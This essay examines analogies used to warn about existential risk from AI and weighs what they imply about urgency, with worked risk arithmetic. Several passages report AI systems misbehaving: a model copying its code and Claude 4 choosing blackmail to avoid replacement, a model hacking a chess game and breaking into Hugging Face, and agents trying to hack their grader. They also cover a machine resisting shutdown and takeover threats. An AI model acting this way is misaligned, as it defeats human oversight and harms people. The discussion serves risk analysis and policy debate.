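# The bus, the cliff and the poison: analogies for existential risk from AI and what they say about urgency

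## What a warning by analogy has to convey

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that advanced AI systems will cause human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. The subject is abstract and has no close precedent, so people who warn about it often use comparisons. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has described a bus driver who heads for a cliff and expects to run out of fuel before reaching it. Other writers describe a friend lifting a vial of poison. Both images suggest that somebody should act at once. Critics such as the researcher Matthew Barnett object to most uses of such analogies in the debate over AI. Whether an analogy supports the urgency it conveys depends partly on the argument it represents.

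### The argument in two premises

*AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, reduces the case for existential risk to two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. "Extremely powerful" means capable enough to threaten humanity's survival. Three outcomes count as a failure to survive: extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a loss of autonomy so complete that people no longer control their own destiny. The paper leaves out the milder case in which AI systems hold political control but let people run their private lives, although a permanent loss of political control would fall under the wider definition given above.

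The argument does not depend on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds every human at almost every mental task. Millions of systems of roughly human ability, in charge of much of the economy and of weapons, might be enough. The second premise is conditional and leaves open whether anyone will ever build such systems, so a person can accept it and still expect humanity to be safe.

Each premise can fail in two ways. The first premise fails if the science proves too hard (a technical plateau, in Cappelen and colleagues' terms) or if humanity bans the research (a cultural plateau). They see obstacles to both, since capabilities have risen quickly and attract much talent and money, and a ban would have to hold among rivals who each stand to gain by carrying on. The second premise fails if powerful systems have goals that give them no reason to destroy humanity (alignment), or if people can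 reliably detect and disable the systems that do have such a reason (oversight). They point to competition between humans and AI systems over scarce resources and control as an obstacle to alignment. Oversight is difficult, they argue, because most safeguards depend on something fallible, such as a human operator or a shutdown switch, and small risks of failure add up over time.

Disaster requires all four escapes to fail, so one can estimate its probability, known in the field as P(doom), by multiplying the chances that each one fails. If each escape has a 50 percent chance of working, given that the ones before it have failed, P(doom) is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25 percent. It rises to about 66 percent if each has only a 10 percent chance of working, and drops to one in 10,000 if each has a 90 percent chance. These inputs are assumptions, and the spread in the results comes entirely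 from them.

The time frame matters even more here. Cappelen and colleagues ask about the next few thousand years. If P(doom) over that span is 6.25 percent, the share of the danger that falls in the coming decade could be anything from almost none to nearly all.

### How an analogy works

An analogy compares a familiar situation, the source, with a less familiar one, the target, to help explain the target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* gives the usual form of an argument from analogy: the source and the target are alike in certain known respects, and the source has some further feature, so the target has that feature too, or a similar one. In 1785, for example, the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that because the other planets, like Earth, orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons, it was "not unreasonable to think" that they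 might have inhabitants.

The economist John Maynard Keynes named the parts of such a comparison. The positive analogy is the accepted likenesses, the negative analogy is the accepted differences, and the neutral analogy is everything true of the source that may or may not be true of the target. The conclusion always comes from the neutral analogy. John Stuart Mill appears to have rejected Reid's argument because its neutral analogy was too large, with too little known about the other properties of planets that might affect life.

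Judging an analogy requires looking at how each likeness relates to the conclusion, rather than counting likenesses, because some make the conclusion less likely. For example, microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, which suggests that simple organisms might live on Mars. Mars today is frozen like Antarctica. Mars 3.5 billion years ago was warmer, and so less like Antarctica, but it was probably a better home for life because cold hinders life.

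Two philosophers of science have tried to make that requirement precise. Mary Hesse required a causal connection, within the source, between the known similarities and the feature that the argument carries over. She also held that an analogy fails once somebody finds an essential difference. For example, physicists had modelled heat on the flow of a fluid, and Hesse held that this analogy became unacceptable when they discovered that heat, unlike fluid, is not conserved. But a difference can be essential to one conclusion and irrelevant to another. Paul Bartha's later account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also sets out, therefore starts from the particular conclusion. It requires a clear link in the source between the known similarities and that conclusion, and no critical difference that would break the link in the target.

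Even an analogy that passes both tests may establish little. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing compounds with a structure similar to morphine's, and saw that one of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curve into an S, an effect researchers had previously seen only with morphine. He conjectured that meperidine might also dull pain. The analogy made this worth testing, and tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and eventually people confirmed it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two meanings of a "plausible" conclusion: that it has some degree of probability, and that it deserves to be taken seriously. Many good analogies support only the second. This limits what an analogy can show about human extinction, since nobody can run the equivalent of Schaumann's trials, and we can't derive a probability from the fact that a warning deserves to be taken seriously.

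In *Analogy*, Gentner (2025) describes how people who line up two situations then project further features of the source onto the target. She calls these projections candidate inferences, and stresses that they may be wrong and need checking against what is known about the target. A listener can thus come away from an analogy with beliefs the speaker never stated, for instance about how near the danger is or how easily one could stop.

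### Illustration and argument by analogy

Some analogies are illustrations, which make a claim clear without being offered as evidence for it, and others are arguments. In *Classifying and Analyzing Analogies*, Waller quotes Samuel Johnson, who compared testimony to an arrow from a longbow, whose force depends on the archer's strength, and argument to an arrow from a crossbow, which flies just as hard when a child shoots it. Johnson's image is an illustration because it makes the distinction vivid but would persuade nobody who doubted it. In an argument by analogy, the speaker infers that what holds of the source also holds of the target, because the two are alike in relevant ways.

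Waller divides arguments by analogy into two kinds, which call for different replies. Some are predictions, as when two friends have agreed about every film, meal and poem so far, and one expects the other to enjoy a novel she has just read and liked. If the friend hates it, the prediction was wrong, but nobody has been inconsistent. Others are demands for consistency. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined that kidnappers had connected you to a gravely ill violinist, who will die unless he shares your kidneys for nine months. She argued that if you think you may disconnect yourself, you should also accept that a woman pregnant as a result of rape may have an abortion. An opponent can dispute the judgement about the violinist or deny that one principle covers both cases.

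Appeals to consistency can also conflict. John Martin Fischer answered Thomson with a story about a starving stranger who knocks at the door of an isolated cabin, where the owner had planned nine months of solitude. Waller expects that most people would feel obliged to take the stranger in, although the owner has done nothing to incur the duty. Waller resolves the conflict by taking Thomson's case to show that people have no duty to lend their bodies to save a life, rather than the broader principle that they have no duty to save a life unless they have taken that duty on.

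An image of a disaster might illustrate a danger that the speaker has argued for on other grounds, predict that AI will go the same way, or press listeners to treat two equal risks alike. Speakers seldom say which they intend, and the wording does not always settle it. Critics should not expect an illustration to prove the claim, but they can fairly ask whether it illustrates the claim accurately, because listeners will draw Gentner's candidate inferences whatever the speaker intended.

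### Five things a warning can convey

According to *Alert and Warning Message Content*, a training page from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency, an effective warning covers the hazard, its location, timing, magnitude and likelihood, the source of the warning, and the protective action to take. In the agency's sample message, about a wildfire approaching a town, only the word "expected" indicates likelihood. PreventionWeb's *Key elements of effective warnings* lists just five elements and leaves out probability. Practice falls short even of that standard. *Content Mapping*, by Sutton, Walpole and colleagues, reports that a large majority of the Wireless Emergency Alerts sent to phones in the United States omit something from at least one of five recommended areas.

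The most useful model here is OASIS's *Common Alerting Protocol Version 1.2*, a 2010 international standard for formatting emergency alerts. Senders must rate a hazard's urgency, severity and certainty separately, each on its own scale. Certainty is "Likely" above a probability of about 50 percent and "Possible" at or below it. Urgency runs from "Immediate" through "Expected", which calls for action within the next hour, to "Future" and "Past". A sender can therefore mark an unlikely event as immediate or a certain one as distant.

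The standard has no entry for whether people could repair the damage, or for what the protective action would cost. For a wildfire this hardly matters, as residents know roughly what an evacuation involves. With AI both points are in dispute. Halting development would mean giving up whatever benefits the technology would have brought, and a mistake that ended humanity would leave nobody to correct it. A warning about existential risk can therefore convey five things:

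- how probable the harm is
- how bad it would be
- how soon it would come
- whether anyone could undo it
- what it would cost to stop

The following sections examine each analogy on these five points, including any points a speaker leaves for the listener to fill in.

### Confidence and urgency

Confidence and urgency are easy to confuse. Confidence is how likely a speaker thinks the bad outcome is. Urgency is how much people lose by acting later instead of now. Suppose, for example, that a house has two problems. A pipe under the kitchen floor is leaking slowly and will certainly cause $10,000 of damage, spread evenly over ten years. A frayed wire has a 2 percent chance of starting a fire tonight, and an electrician is coming in the morning.

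| | Slow leak | Frayed wire |
|---|---|---|
| How probable | Certain | 2 percent |
| How bad | $10,000 of damage | $300,000 of damage, perhaps deaths |
| How soon | Gradually, over ten years | Tonight |
| Whether anyone could undo it | Yes, with a new floor | The house perhaps, the deaths no |
| What stopping costs | A plumber's bill | A night without power in one room |

Leaving the deaths aside, the leak has the larger expected loss, at $10,000, compared with $6,000 for the wire (2 percent of $300,000). But waiting a day to call the plumber costs less than $3, while waiting a night to switch off the circuit costs the whole expected $6,000. The householder should be far more confident about the leak but should still deal with the wire first.

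The same separation applies to the two-premise argument. Some defenders of a technical plateau say that larger language models will never learn to plan, or that developers will run out of human-written text to train them on. Cappelen and colleagues reply that such objections may bear more on the next few decades than on the next few millennia. If that is right, the objections reduce the urgency of the problem and leave long-run confidence nearly untouched. Accumulating risk has a similar effect. A danger of one in a thousand each year amounts to about 63 percent over a thousand years, and yet one year of delay adds only a thousandth. (With eight billion lives at stake, a thousandth is still eight million in expectation, so the severity of a harm can make even a small yearly risk urgent, provided that acting would remove it.)

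A distant harm can also require action soon. If builders are going to pour concrete over the leaking pipe on Friday, the householder needs a plumber by Thursday, even though the damage is as far off as before. Cappelen and colleagues describe similar "points of no return" for AI. They say that as people build the technology into their private lives, culture and economies, they will find it increasingly hard to resist its further development. The last good opportunity to stop could then pass years before any harm appears.

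## The bus driver who expects to run out of fuel

In October 2019 Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the most widely used AI textbook, published a book, *Human Compatible*, and an opinion article in the New York Times. In the article Russell argued that researchers must change how they build AI. If they failed, people would have to curtail AI research and forgo its "enormous benefits", or risk losing control of their own future. Some sceptics in the field thought researchers could instead carry on as before because superintelligent machines would never arrive. Russell compared these sceptics to a bus driver, with all of humanity on board, who admits that he is driving as fast as he can toward a cliff but adds, "trust me, we'll run out of gas before we get there!" Russell wrote that he would "rather not take the risk".

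The same driver appears in *Human Compatible*, where Russell accuses parts of the AI community of "denialism". The speeding bus suggests an emergency, but in the book Russell adds a qualification that he left out of the newspaper article. He does not claim that AI will necessarily succeed, and he thinks it "quite unlikely that it will happen in the next few years".

### What the comparison answers

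Russell had made the point before without the bus analogy. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, surveyed AI researchers and concluded that few saw a threat to humanity. Dafoe and Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) with a story from physics. On September 11, 1933, Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Less than 24 hours later, Leo Szilard invented the neutron-induced chain reaction. The story shows that an eminent expert can be badly wrong about what is impossible, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

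The bus analogy is a better argument because it works even if the sceptic is probably right. In Waller's terms, it is a demand for consistency. Anyone who would reject the driver's excuse should also reject the researcher's. If the driver is 95 percent sure that the tank will run dry in time, there is still a 5 percent chance that he kills everyone on board. A researcher who is 95 percent sure that superhuman AI will never arrive, and who has no other reason to think it safe, is in the same position.

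But many of Russell's opponents do have other reasons, and unlike the driver, they don't admit that there is a cliff. Russell quotes several of them in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, an article based on a chapter of the book. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, held that AI systems will have no destructive drives unless people build them in. The psychologist Steven Pinker trusted the safety culture of advanced societies to deal with serious risks. Someone who agrees with LeCun and also doubts that superintelligence will arrive has two reasons not to worry, and the bus analogy answers only the doubt about its arrival. Russell answers LeCun's argument separately, but a listener who hears only about the bus may assume that the sceptics have already conceded the danger.

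### A looser version

Russell also used the bus in an interview with the journalist Danny Fortson when the book came out. He said that we are in a fast-moving bus, that "no one has any plans to stop", and that it is going "off the cliff". He left out the excuse about fuel, so he was no longer using the comparison to answer sceptics.

| | The New York Times version | The interview version |
|---|---|---|
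| Driver | Researchers who pursue superhuman AI and say it will never arrive | Nobody in particular |
| Passengers | All of humanity | "We" |
| Fuel | Whatever progress depends on, such as ideas, data and computing power | Not mentioned |
| Cliff | Loss of control to machines more capable than people | The same, but now the bus's destination |
| Brakes | Curtailing AI research | Nobody plans to use them |

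In the New York Times version, the bus will go over the cliff if the fuel lasts. The interview version has no such condition, and the bus is simply heading over the cliff. Russell assumed the cliff was there both times, but the newspaper's readers had just read his reasons for believing in it.

Headline writers have left out even more. The blog post *AI Heading off a Cliff?* (2019) shared a California Magazine piece about Russell headlined "Warning! AI Is Heading for a Cliff". Fortune (2023) published a report on a London technology festival with "We're running at full speed toward a cliff" in the headline. The article discusses Russell at length, including his call for regulation, but never explains why an AI system would escape human control.

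Neither version gives a probability or a distance. In both, everyone dies, so nobody is left to repair the harm. The image misleads most about what people would lose by stopping. A driver who brakes loses a few minutes, but just before he introduced the driver, Russell had counted the "enormous benefits" of AI among the things that people would give up. The image also leaves out his preferred remedy of building AI differently. Fortson came closer to that remedy when he wrote that we can turn the bus around.

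### Why Russell expects a cliff

Russell's case rests on what he calls the standard model of AI. Machines have no objectives of their own, so people supply them, and a more intelligent machine is more likely to achieve them. This goes wrong when the objective omits something people care about. Russell imagines a superintelligent climate system with the task of restoring carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels. The system works out that it can do this by reducing the human population to zero. In another example, from the book, people ask for a cure for cancer and the machine gives every living person tumours, because that is the fastest way to run the trials. He thinks nobody can write down everything people value, completely and correctly, so he expects omissions like these.

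People could correct a mistaken objective if they could switch the machine off. Russell argues that a superintelligent machine would stop them, even without any wish to live, because it cannot achieve its objective once it is off. Expecting to outwit it would be like expecting to beat AlphaGo, the champion Go program, "just by putting stones on the right squares".

Russell's solution is a machine that aims only to satisfy human preferences but remains uncertain what they are. If someone reaches for the off switch, the machine takes this as evidence that it is doing something unwanted, and lets them turn it off. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) found this encouraging but pointed to a problem with choosing the machine's initial range of guesses about what a person wants. If the range is too narrow, the machine may never discover that she values paperclips at 80 cents on weekends and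 12 cents on weekdays. If the range includes every conceivable preference, the machine will learn only what she wanted at one particular minute in one particular room. Russell concedes that there is "no working example" of a system that solves this.

These arguments give a reason to expect a cliff on one road, where developers give very capable machines fixed objectives and the machines gain enough power to pursue them. They don't show how likely developers are to take that road or how soon they would reach the cliff.

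### How the fuel has lasted

When Russell wrote, some prominent researchers did expect the fuel to run out. His main example was a report from AI100, a long-running study of the field, whose panel wrote that there was "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible". Russell complained that the panel gave no evidence, and wondered what evidence could show that no arrangement of atoms outperforms a human brain. But in a July 2024 talk titled *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell (2024) said that "almost no one thinks that this is impossible".

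Results from 2026 have further weakened the fuel excuse. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, according to the newsletter Understanding AI in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Scores on a reasoning test also rose quickly. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March with the paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people could solve every environment in it, while the leading models scored under 1 percent. By November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup, according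 to ARC Prize results that the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Mowshowitz reported a score of 79 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

A proof and a puzzle test do not amount to superintelligence, and AI progress could still stall before reaching it. But anyone who now expects a plateau has to expect it above the level of work that mathematicians had been unable to do for more than 160 years.

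None of this is evidence about the cliff. In the two-premise argument, the fuel belongs to the first premise, that superhuman AI will arrive, and the cliff to the second, that it would bring disaster if it did. Suppose that in 2019 someone gave the first a 50 percent chance and the second 10 percent, for a total risk of 5 percent. If the results of 2026 raise the first figure to 95 percent, the total becomes 9.5 percent. Even complete certainty about the fuel could only double the original total. Someone who thinks there is no cliff may be surprised by a fuller tank, but has no reason to be more worried by it.

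### Doubts about the cliff

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are sceptics of this kind. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they accept that AI capabilities are likely to increase indefinitely but dispute that greater capability necessarily leads to greater power. They think a system becomes dangerous on a large scale only if it gains a great deal of control over the world, and that institutions can prevent this without first solving the problem of objectives.

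Their main argument is that a company will not give a system consequential decisions until it has performed reliably on lesser ones. They imagine a robot whose owner tells it to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it breaks traffic laws or steals the paperclips, the owner shuts it down and the maker redesigns it, long before anyone lets it run a factory. So the over-literal machine in Russell's examples would fail its early tests.

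A machine could also pass those tests by behaving well until it had enough power to stop doing so. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models, but they regard it as an engineering problem. Developers can inspect a system's internals and use other AI systems to help detect deception, and defences such as cybersecurity would limit the damage from any deceptive system they missed.

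Russell answered a version of this argument in 2019, in a reply to Pinker. He wrote that a safety culture works because people point out possible failures and find ways to prevent them, so having one can't be a reason to stop pointing out failures. That is a fair answer to complacency about accidents, but Narayanan and Kapoor, who want audits, monitoring and fail-safes, are not complacent. They disagree with Russell mainly about whether such ordinary measures will be enough.

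Gardels, in *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*, describes how a frontier model from OpenAI hacked into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, "by its own reasoning". Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to grant access in steps, as a system earns trust, but this model took access that nobody had granted. That counts against relying on adoption as the filter, but less against their other defences, since a model that breaks into one company is still far from one that no one can stop.

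Narayanan and Kapoor also call catastrophic misalignment (an AI system doing immense harm because its goals differ from its makers' intentions) a "speculative" risk, meaning that its true probability might be zero and that research could reveal this. Early in 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 percent chance of hitting Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. But until such a question is settled, people have to act on the estimate they have. Astronomers could also track YR4 without any danger of causing the collision, whereas some of the most informative evidence about highly capable AI may come only from building it.

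The two writers also think that braking could do harm. They argue that drastic measures designed for uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology, because they concentrate power in few hands. The writers worry more about inequality, mass surveillance and the erosion of democracy, which concentrated power tends to worsen.

### How far away the cliff is

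A person can accept that the cliff exists and still think it is too far away to worry about. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared the worry to fearing "overpopulation on the planet Mars". The bus analogy doesn't answer him, because his objection is about how far away the cliff is, not whether the fuel will last, so Russell used another comparison. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to strike Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to begin work on a defence. When to start depends on how long the solution takes as well as on when the harm arrives.

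Russell's own estimates in those years put superintelligence decades away. In Etzioni's 2016 survey, he and most other respondents said it was more than 25 years off. He told Fortson that it would probably arrive within his children's lifetime, which Fortson took to mean the next 70 or 80 years, but added that he was probably wrong. The New York Times article allowed about a decade for the research needed to make AI safe. Taken at face value, these figures leave decades to spare. The case for starting at once came from their uncertainty, because if there was even a modest chance that superhuman AI would arrive within ten years, a ten-year research programme was already due.

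Starting research is a much milder response than braking. In *Human Compatible*, Russell ended his survey of the debate with a joke from Slate Star Codex in which the "skeptics" think a couple of bright people should start work on the problem but nobody should panic or ban AI research, and the "believers" think the same thing in the opposite order. The image of a bus carrying all of humanity conveys far more urgency than the policy Russell endorsed alongside it.

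Estimates of the distance now differ widely. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because people and organisations adopt new tools slowly. They cite an August 2024 survey in which 40 percent of US adults used generative AI, although it accounted for no more than 3.5 percent of working hours. By contrast, *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano opened a lecture in Toronto in November 2026 by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover he meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and that a person trying to stop them would be as ineffective as one trying to stop the US military. Slow adoption would offer little protection against such a takeover, because a system able to seize access would not need people to adopt it.

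An article from the Brookings Institution takes a position between these. It accepts that the existential risk is real but ranks other risks from AI as more urgent. This is coherent, just as a householder can fix a frayed wire before a leaking pipe, but it holds only if preparation can safely wait. Russell has come to think it can't. He says in the conversation Gardels reports that the decisive moment comes when the time left before people lose control is shorter than the time needed to solve the control problem, and that most of the people he talks to believe that moment has passed.

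### More than one driver

Unlike a bus, AI development has no single driver or brake pedal, and Russell's later interviews are largely about that difference. The show notes to The Trajectory's *Avoiding the Cliff of Uncontrollable AI*, a 2025 interview with him, compare the race between AI developers to a prisoner's dilemma. Each company does better by carrying on, whatever its rivals do, even though all of them might prefer that everybody stopped.

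One chief executive told Russell that leaders who slow down will "just get replaced", according to *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025). At a summit in New Delhi, Russell said he believed that the head of every major AI company "wants to disarm" but cannot do so "unilaterally" (Bove, 2026, *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race*). He also told Gardels's colleague Nils Gilman that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had both said they would stop if everyone else did.

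Governments face a similar temptation. Alex Younger, a former head of the British intelligence service MI6, told the 2023 festival that rules that made innovation too difficult would leave Britain dependent on China for basic goods and services.

The driver's excuse has changed too. In 2019 he said the bus would run out of fuel before it reached the cliff. By Russell's account, the heads of the leading companies now put the chance of extinction, if they succeed, at anywhere from 10 to 50 percent, and they keep going because somebody else would take over if they stopped. The original analogy doesn't answer that excuse, since these drivers already agree that the fuel may last and the cliff may be real.

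In reply, Russell looks to governments rather than the drivers, because governments could stop all the companies at once. He wants them to set "red lines". The AI in Business Podcast's *Human Compatible AI and AGI Risks* (2025), a reissue of the Trajectory interview, lists bans on systems that copy themselves, break into other systems, impersonate people or improve themselves without human oversight. In 2023 he suggested that regulators take an offending system off the market immediately and fine its developer 10 percent of annual revenue. A company would then lose by crossing a red line even if its rivals crossed it too.

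Narayanan and Kapoor agree that regulation can end such races, and are more hopeful about it. Steamboat operators, mine owners and meatpackers once competed by neglecting safety, and stopped when regulators made them bear the costs. They also see no straightforward reason for countries to race each other into accidents, because a country that regulates badly suffers most of the accidents itself. They compare AI with nuclear power, which had no equivalent of the arms race in nuclear weapons, and leave military AI out of their analysis. The argument works for harms that stay mostly within the country that allowed them. But if Russell is right about the cliff, a country that left the race would suffer the same catastrophe as the countries still in it.

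## The cliff hidden in fog and the runaway train

Unlike Russell's driver, who can see the cliff and argues only about the fuel, the driver in Yoshua Bengio's analogy can't see the road. Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, the technique behind today's leading AI systems, told a conference in Montreal in October 2024 that AI development is like driving on a winding mountain road in fog. He said there "might be a precipice" ahead, but scientists lack the evidence to tell, as Lowey (2024) reports in *AI development is like speeding in a car*.

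Bengio gave a fuller version in June 2025, when he launched LawZero, a nonprofit for AI safety research. In *Introducing LawZero*, he imagines driving with his loved ones up a newly built road that has no signs or guardrails and is covered in thick fog. He may be the first person to take this route, and there is an "incredible prize" at the top. Through gaps in the fog he glimpses steep drops on either side. If he takes a turn too quickly, the car could end up in a ditch or, at worst, go over a cliff.

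As a warning, Bengio's version conveys more than Russell's. The prize represents what people would give up by stopping, the ditch a harm they could recover from, and the cliff a harm they could not. Bengio gives no probability or distance, but the fog makes clear that he doesn't claim to know them.

Ignorance alone doesn't justify alarm, since fog can hide a meadow as easily as a cliff. Bengio bases his concern on how AI models have recently behaved. In one experiment, a model that learned it would be replaced secretly copied its code into the system where the new version would run. Anthropic reported that Claude 4 could choose to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. Another model hacked the computer to win when it was losing at chess. These cases show that models can pursue goals nobody intended, but they are weak evidence of how far off a catastrophe might be.

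Bengio's remedy is closer to a guardrail than a brake. He wants to build a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. It would estimate whether another system's proposed action was likely to cause harm, and the action would be blocked if it was. In January he told Fortune (2026) that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the previous year because his research pointed to a technical solution. A good guardrail would make a fall less likely at any speed, so it would reduce both the total risk and the urgency of braking.

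Sans, in *From Scientist AI to AGI Mythology*, complains that Bengio never explains who built the car or why it is moving. Bengio does answer the second point in the LawZero announcement, where he blames competition between companies and between countries. But the complaint identifies a weakness in the analogy. A mountain road exists before anyone drives on it, whereas AI developers build the road as they go, and their choices help determine whether it leads to a cliff.

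### Why a train needs an early decision

David Krueger, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter The Real AI, combines Bengio's fog with a runaway train in an essay calling for an immediate halt to AI development. He studied for his master's degree under Bengio and, according to Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, later helped set up one of the first government institutes for research on advanced AI risks, in Britain.

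Krueger accepts that there may be no cliff. But if there is one, it could be anywhere, and a train in fog can stop in time only if it is moving very slowly. He doubts that forecasts can show where it is. Progress on standard measures has been fairly regular, but those measures don't track the things people care about, and the trends could break. For example, AI systems might discover much better learning algorithms or become able to acquire energy and other physical resources for themselves.

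Krueger also thinks people don't know which abilities to look for. Developers test for obvious dangers, such as help with biological weapons, but they may miss others, just as a weak chess player can expect to lose to a much stronger one without knowing how. A system's known limitations don't reassure him much either. A system with no long-term memory, for instance, might pay or trick people into providing one.

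A train also keeps moving after the driver applies the brakes. Krueger expects politics to cause most of the delay in stopping AI. The US government would have to decide to stop, reach an agreement with China and perhaps a few other powers, and then bring in the rest of the world. Meanwhile, the brakes are wearing out as AI companies grow richer, manufacturers produce more chips, and people build AI into more of the economy.

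Some people in AI safety would rather continue developing AI until the danger is clearer. Krueger replies that this plan works only if someone knows where the edge is, the train brakes before reaching it, and nobody disables the brakes in the meantime. If each condition had an independent 80 percent chance of being met, all three would be met only 51 percent of the time.

The same arithmetic counts against Krueger's own plan, which needs a decision in Washington, a deal with China and the cooperation of everyone else. But his plan doesn't require anyone to locate the cliff, and if an early attempt fails, there may be time for another.

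### The cost of a year's delay

Krueger gives no figures, but an invented example shows what his argument depends on. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that a cliff exists. If it does, it is equally likely to be anywhere in the next 20 years of travel. A year of travel is the progress AI makes in a year at its present pace. The stopping distance, which is how much further AI would advance between the decision to halt and actually halting, is three years of travel.

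If the driver brakes today, the train still covers three of those 20 years, so the remaining risk is 30 percent × 3/20, or 4.5 percent. If the driver waits a year, the train covers four, and the risk is 6 percent. Each year of delay adds 1.5 percentage points. If the same 30 percent is spread over 100 years of travel, each year of delay adds only 0.3 points.

| When the driver brakes | Risk if the cliff could be anywhere in the next 20 years | Risk if it could be anywhere in the next 100 years |
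|---|---|---|
| Today | 4.5% | 0.9% |
| In 1 year | 6% | 1.2% |
| In 5 years | 12% | 2.4% |
| Never | 30% | 30% |

Two people who held these views would both put P(doom) at 30 percent, but a year's delay would do five times as much harm on one view as on the other.

Confidence and urgency can even move in opposite directions. Suppose the train in the 20-year case runs for ten years without meeting a cliff. The chance that one still lies ahead falls from 30 percent to about 18 percent, because the train has safely passed half of the places where it might have been. But the remaining risk is spread over only ten years, so each further year of delay adds about 1.8 percentage points of risk instead of 1.5. The passengers should be less worried about the journey as a whole but slightly more worried about the coming year.

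Waiting adds more risk if the brakes are wearing down. If each year of delay also adds six months of travel to the stopping distance, that year adds 2.25 points of risk instead of 1.5.

Speed has a similar effect, because a faster train covers more ground while governments negotiate. If AI progress doubled in pace, the train would travel as far during three years of negotiation as it now does in six, and a decision to stop today would leave a risk of 9 percent. At half the present pace, the risk would be 2.25 percent. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), says that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build its successors. If he is right, a stopping distance based on last year's pace is already too short.

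### Sight and stopping distance

All these figures apply only if the driver can see nothing ahead. If the driver can see four years ahead and needs three to stop, the train can safely continue until a cliff comes into view, even if a cliff almost certainly exists.

If negotiating a stop takes three years and the driver can see only two years ahead, waiting to see the cliff means seeing it too late. The risk of going over is then the full 30 percent chance that there is a cliff. At half speed, the three years of negotiation would cover only the distance now travelled in a year and a half, so the driver could stop in time. Slowing down can therefore make it safe to wait for evidence, even for someone who doesn't want to stop.

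For AI, seeing ahead means recognising a dangerous system before it can do irreversible harm. The break-in at Hugging Face suggests how much warning people might get. Amodei describes a swarm of AI agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system that was grading them. The damage was small, but he worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

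That would be closer to Bengio's ditch than to his cliff. But if Amodei's estimate is right, the incident gave at most a year's warning of a serious disaster, which is probably less time than a treaty would take. The incident also gives some support to the view that dangerous behaviour will appear early, since it exposed the problem while the harm was still minor. It can't show whether the same would be true of a more capable system.

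### Costs, better research and gradual harm

The calculation shows how much risk a delay in braking adds, but it leaves out the harm that braking could do. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, so a halt could be fatal for some patients. He also thinks that if democracies don't build the technology, authoritarian governments will. Someone who accepts both claims might still brake to avoid 1.5 percentage points of extinction risk a year, but not to avoid 0.3 or 0.03. The decision therefore depends on the size of the yearly risk, which the cliff analogy doesn't specify.

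Another objection is that if a pause is meant to give safety researchers more time, they may achieve more by studying advanced models than by studying today's. Krueger attributes this argument to others in his field and rejects it, but it is stronger than he acknowledges.

Suppose the halt in the 20-year example is temporary, and research during it removes half of the risk that lies beyond the stopping point. Braking today would leave 4.5 points plus half of the other 25.5, for a total of about 17 percent. Braking in two years would leave 7.5 points plus whatever part of the other 22.5 researchers failed to remove. The later pause would be better if research on the newer models removed more than 57 percent of that remainder, only slightly more than the half removed by pausing today.

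This result assumes the brakes will still work in two years. Suppose the later research would remove 65 percent of the remainder, so that waiting leaves a total risk of 15.4 percent. If there is also a one-in-five chance that the brakes fail before then, the total risk rises to 18.3 percent, and braking today is the better choice, provided the brakes work today.

Amodei used to find the objection persuasive. He thinks the 2023 proposals to pause or slow AI "made little sense", because researchers could learn little about dangerous models from the weak ones they had. He compares this to studying human psychology through "experiments on bacteria". He now describes current models as an "almost endless gold mine" of insight, and believes that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. People who still want to wait for better models need to explain what researchers could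 learn from them that they can't learn from today's.

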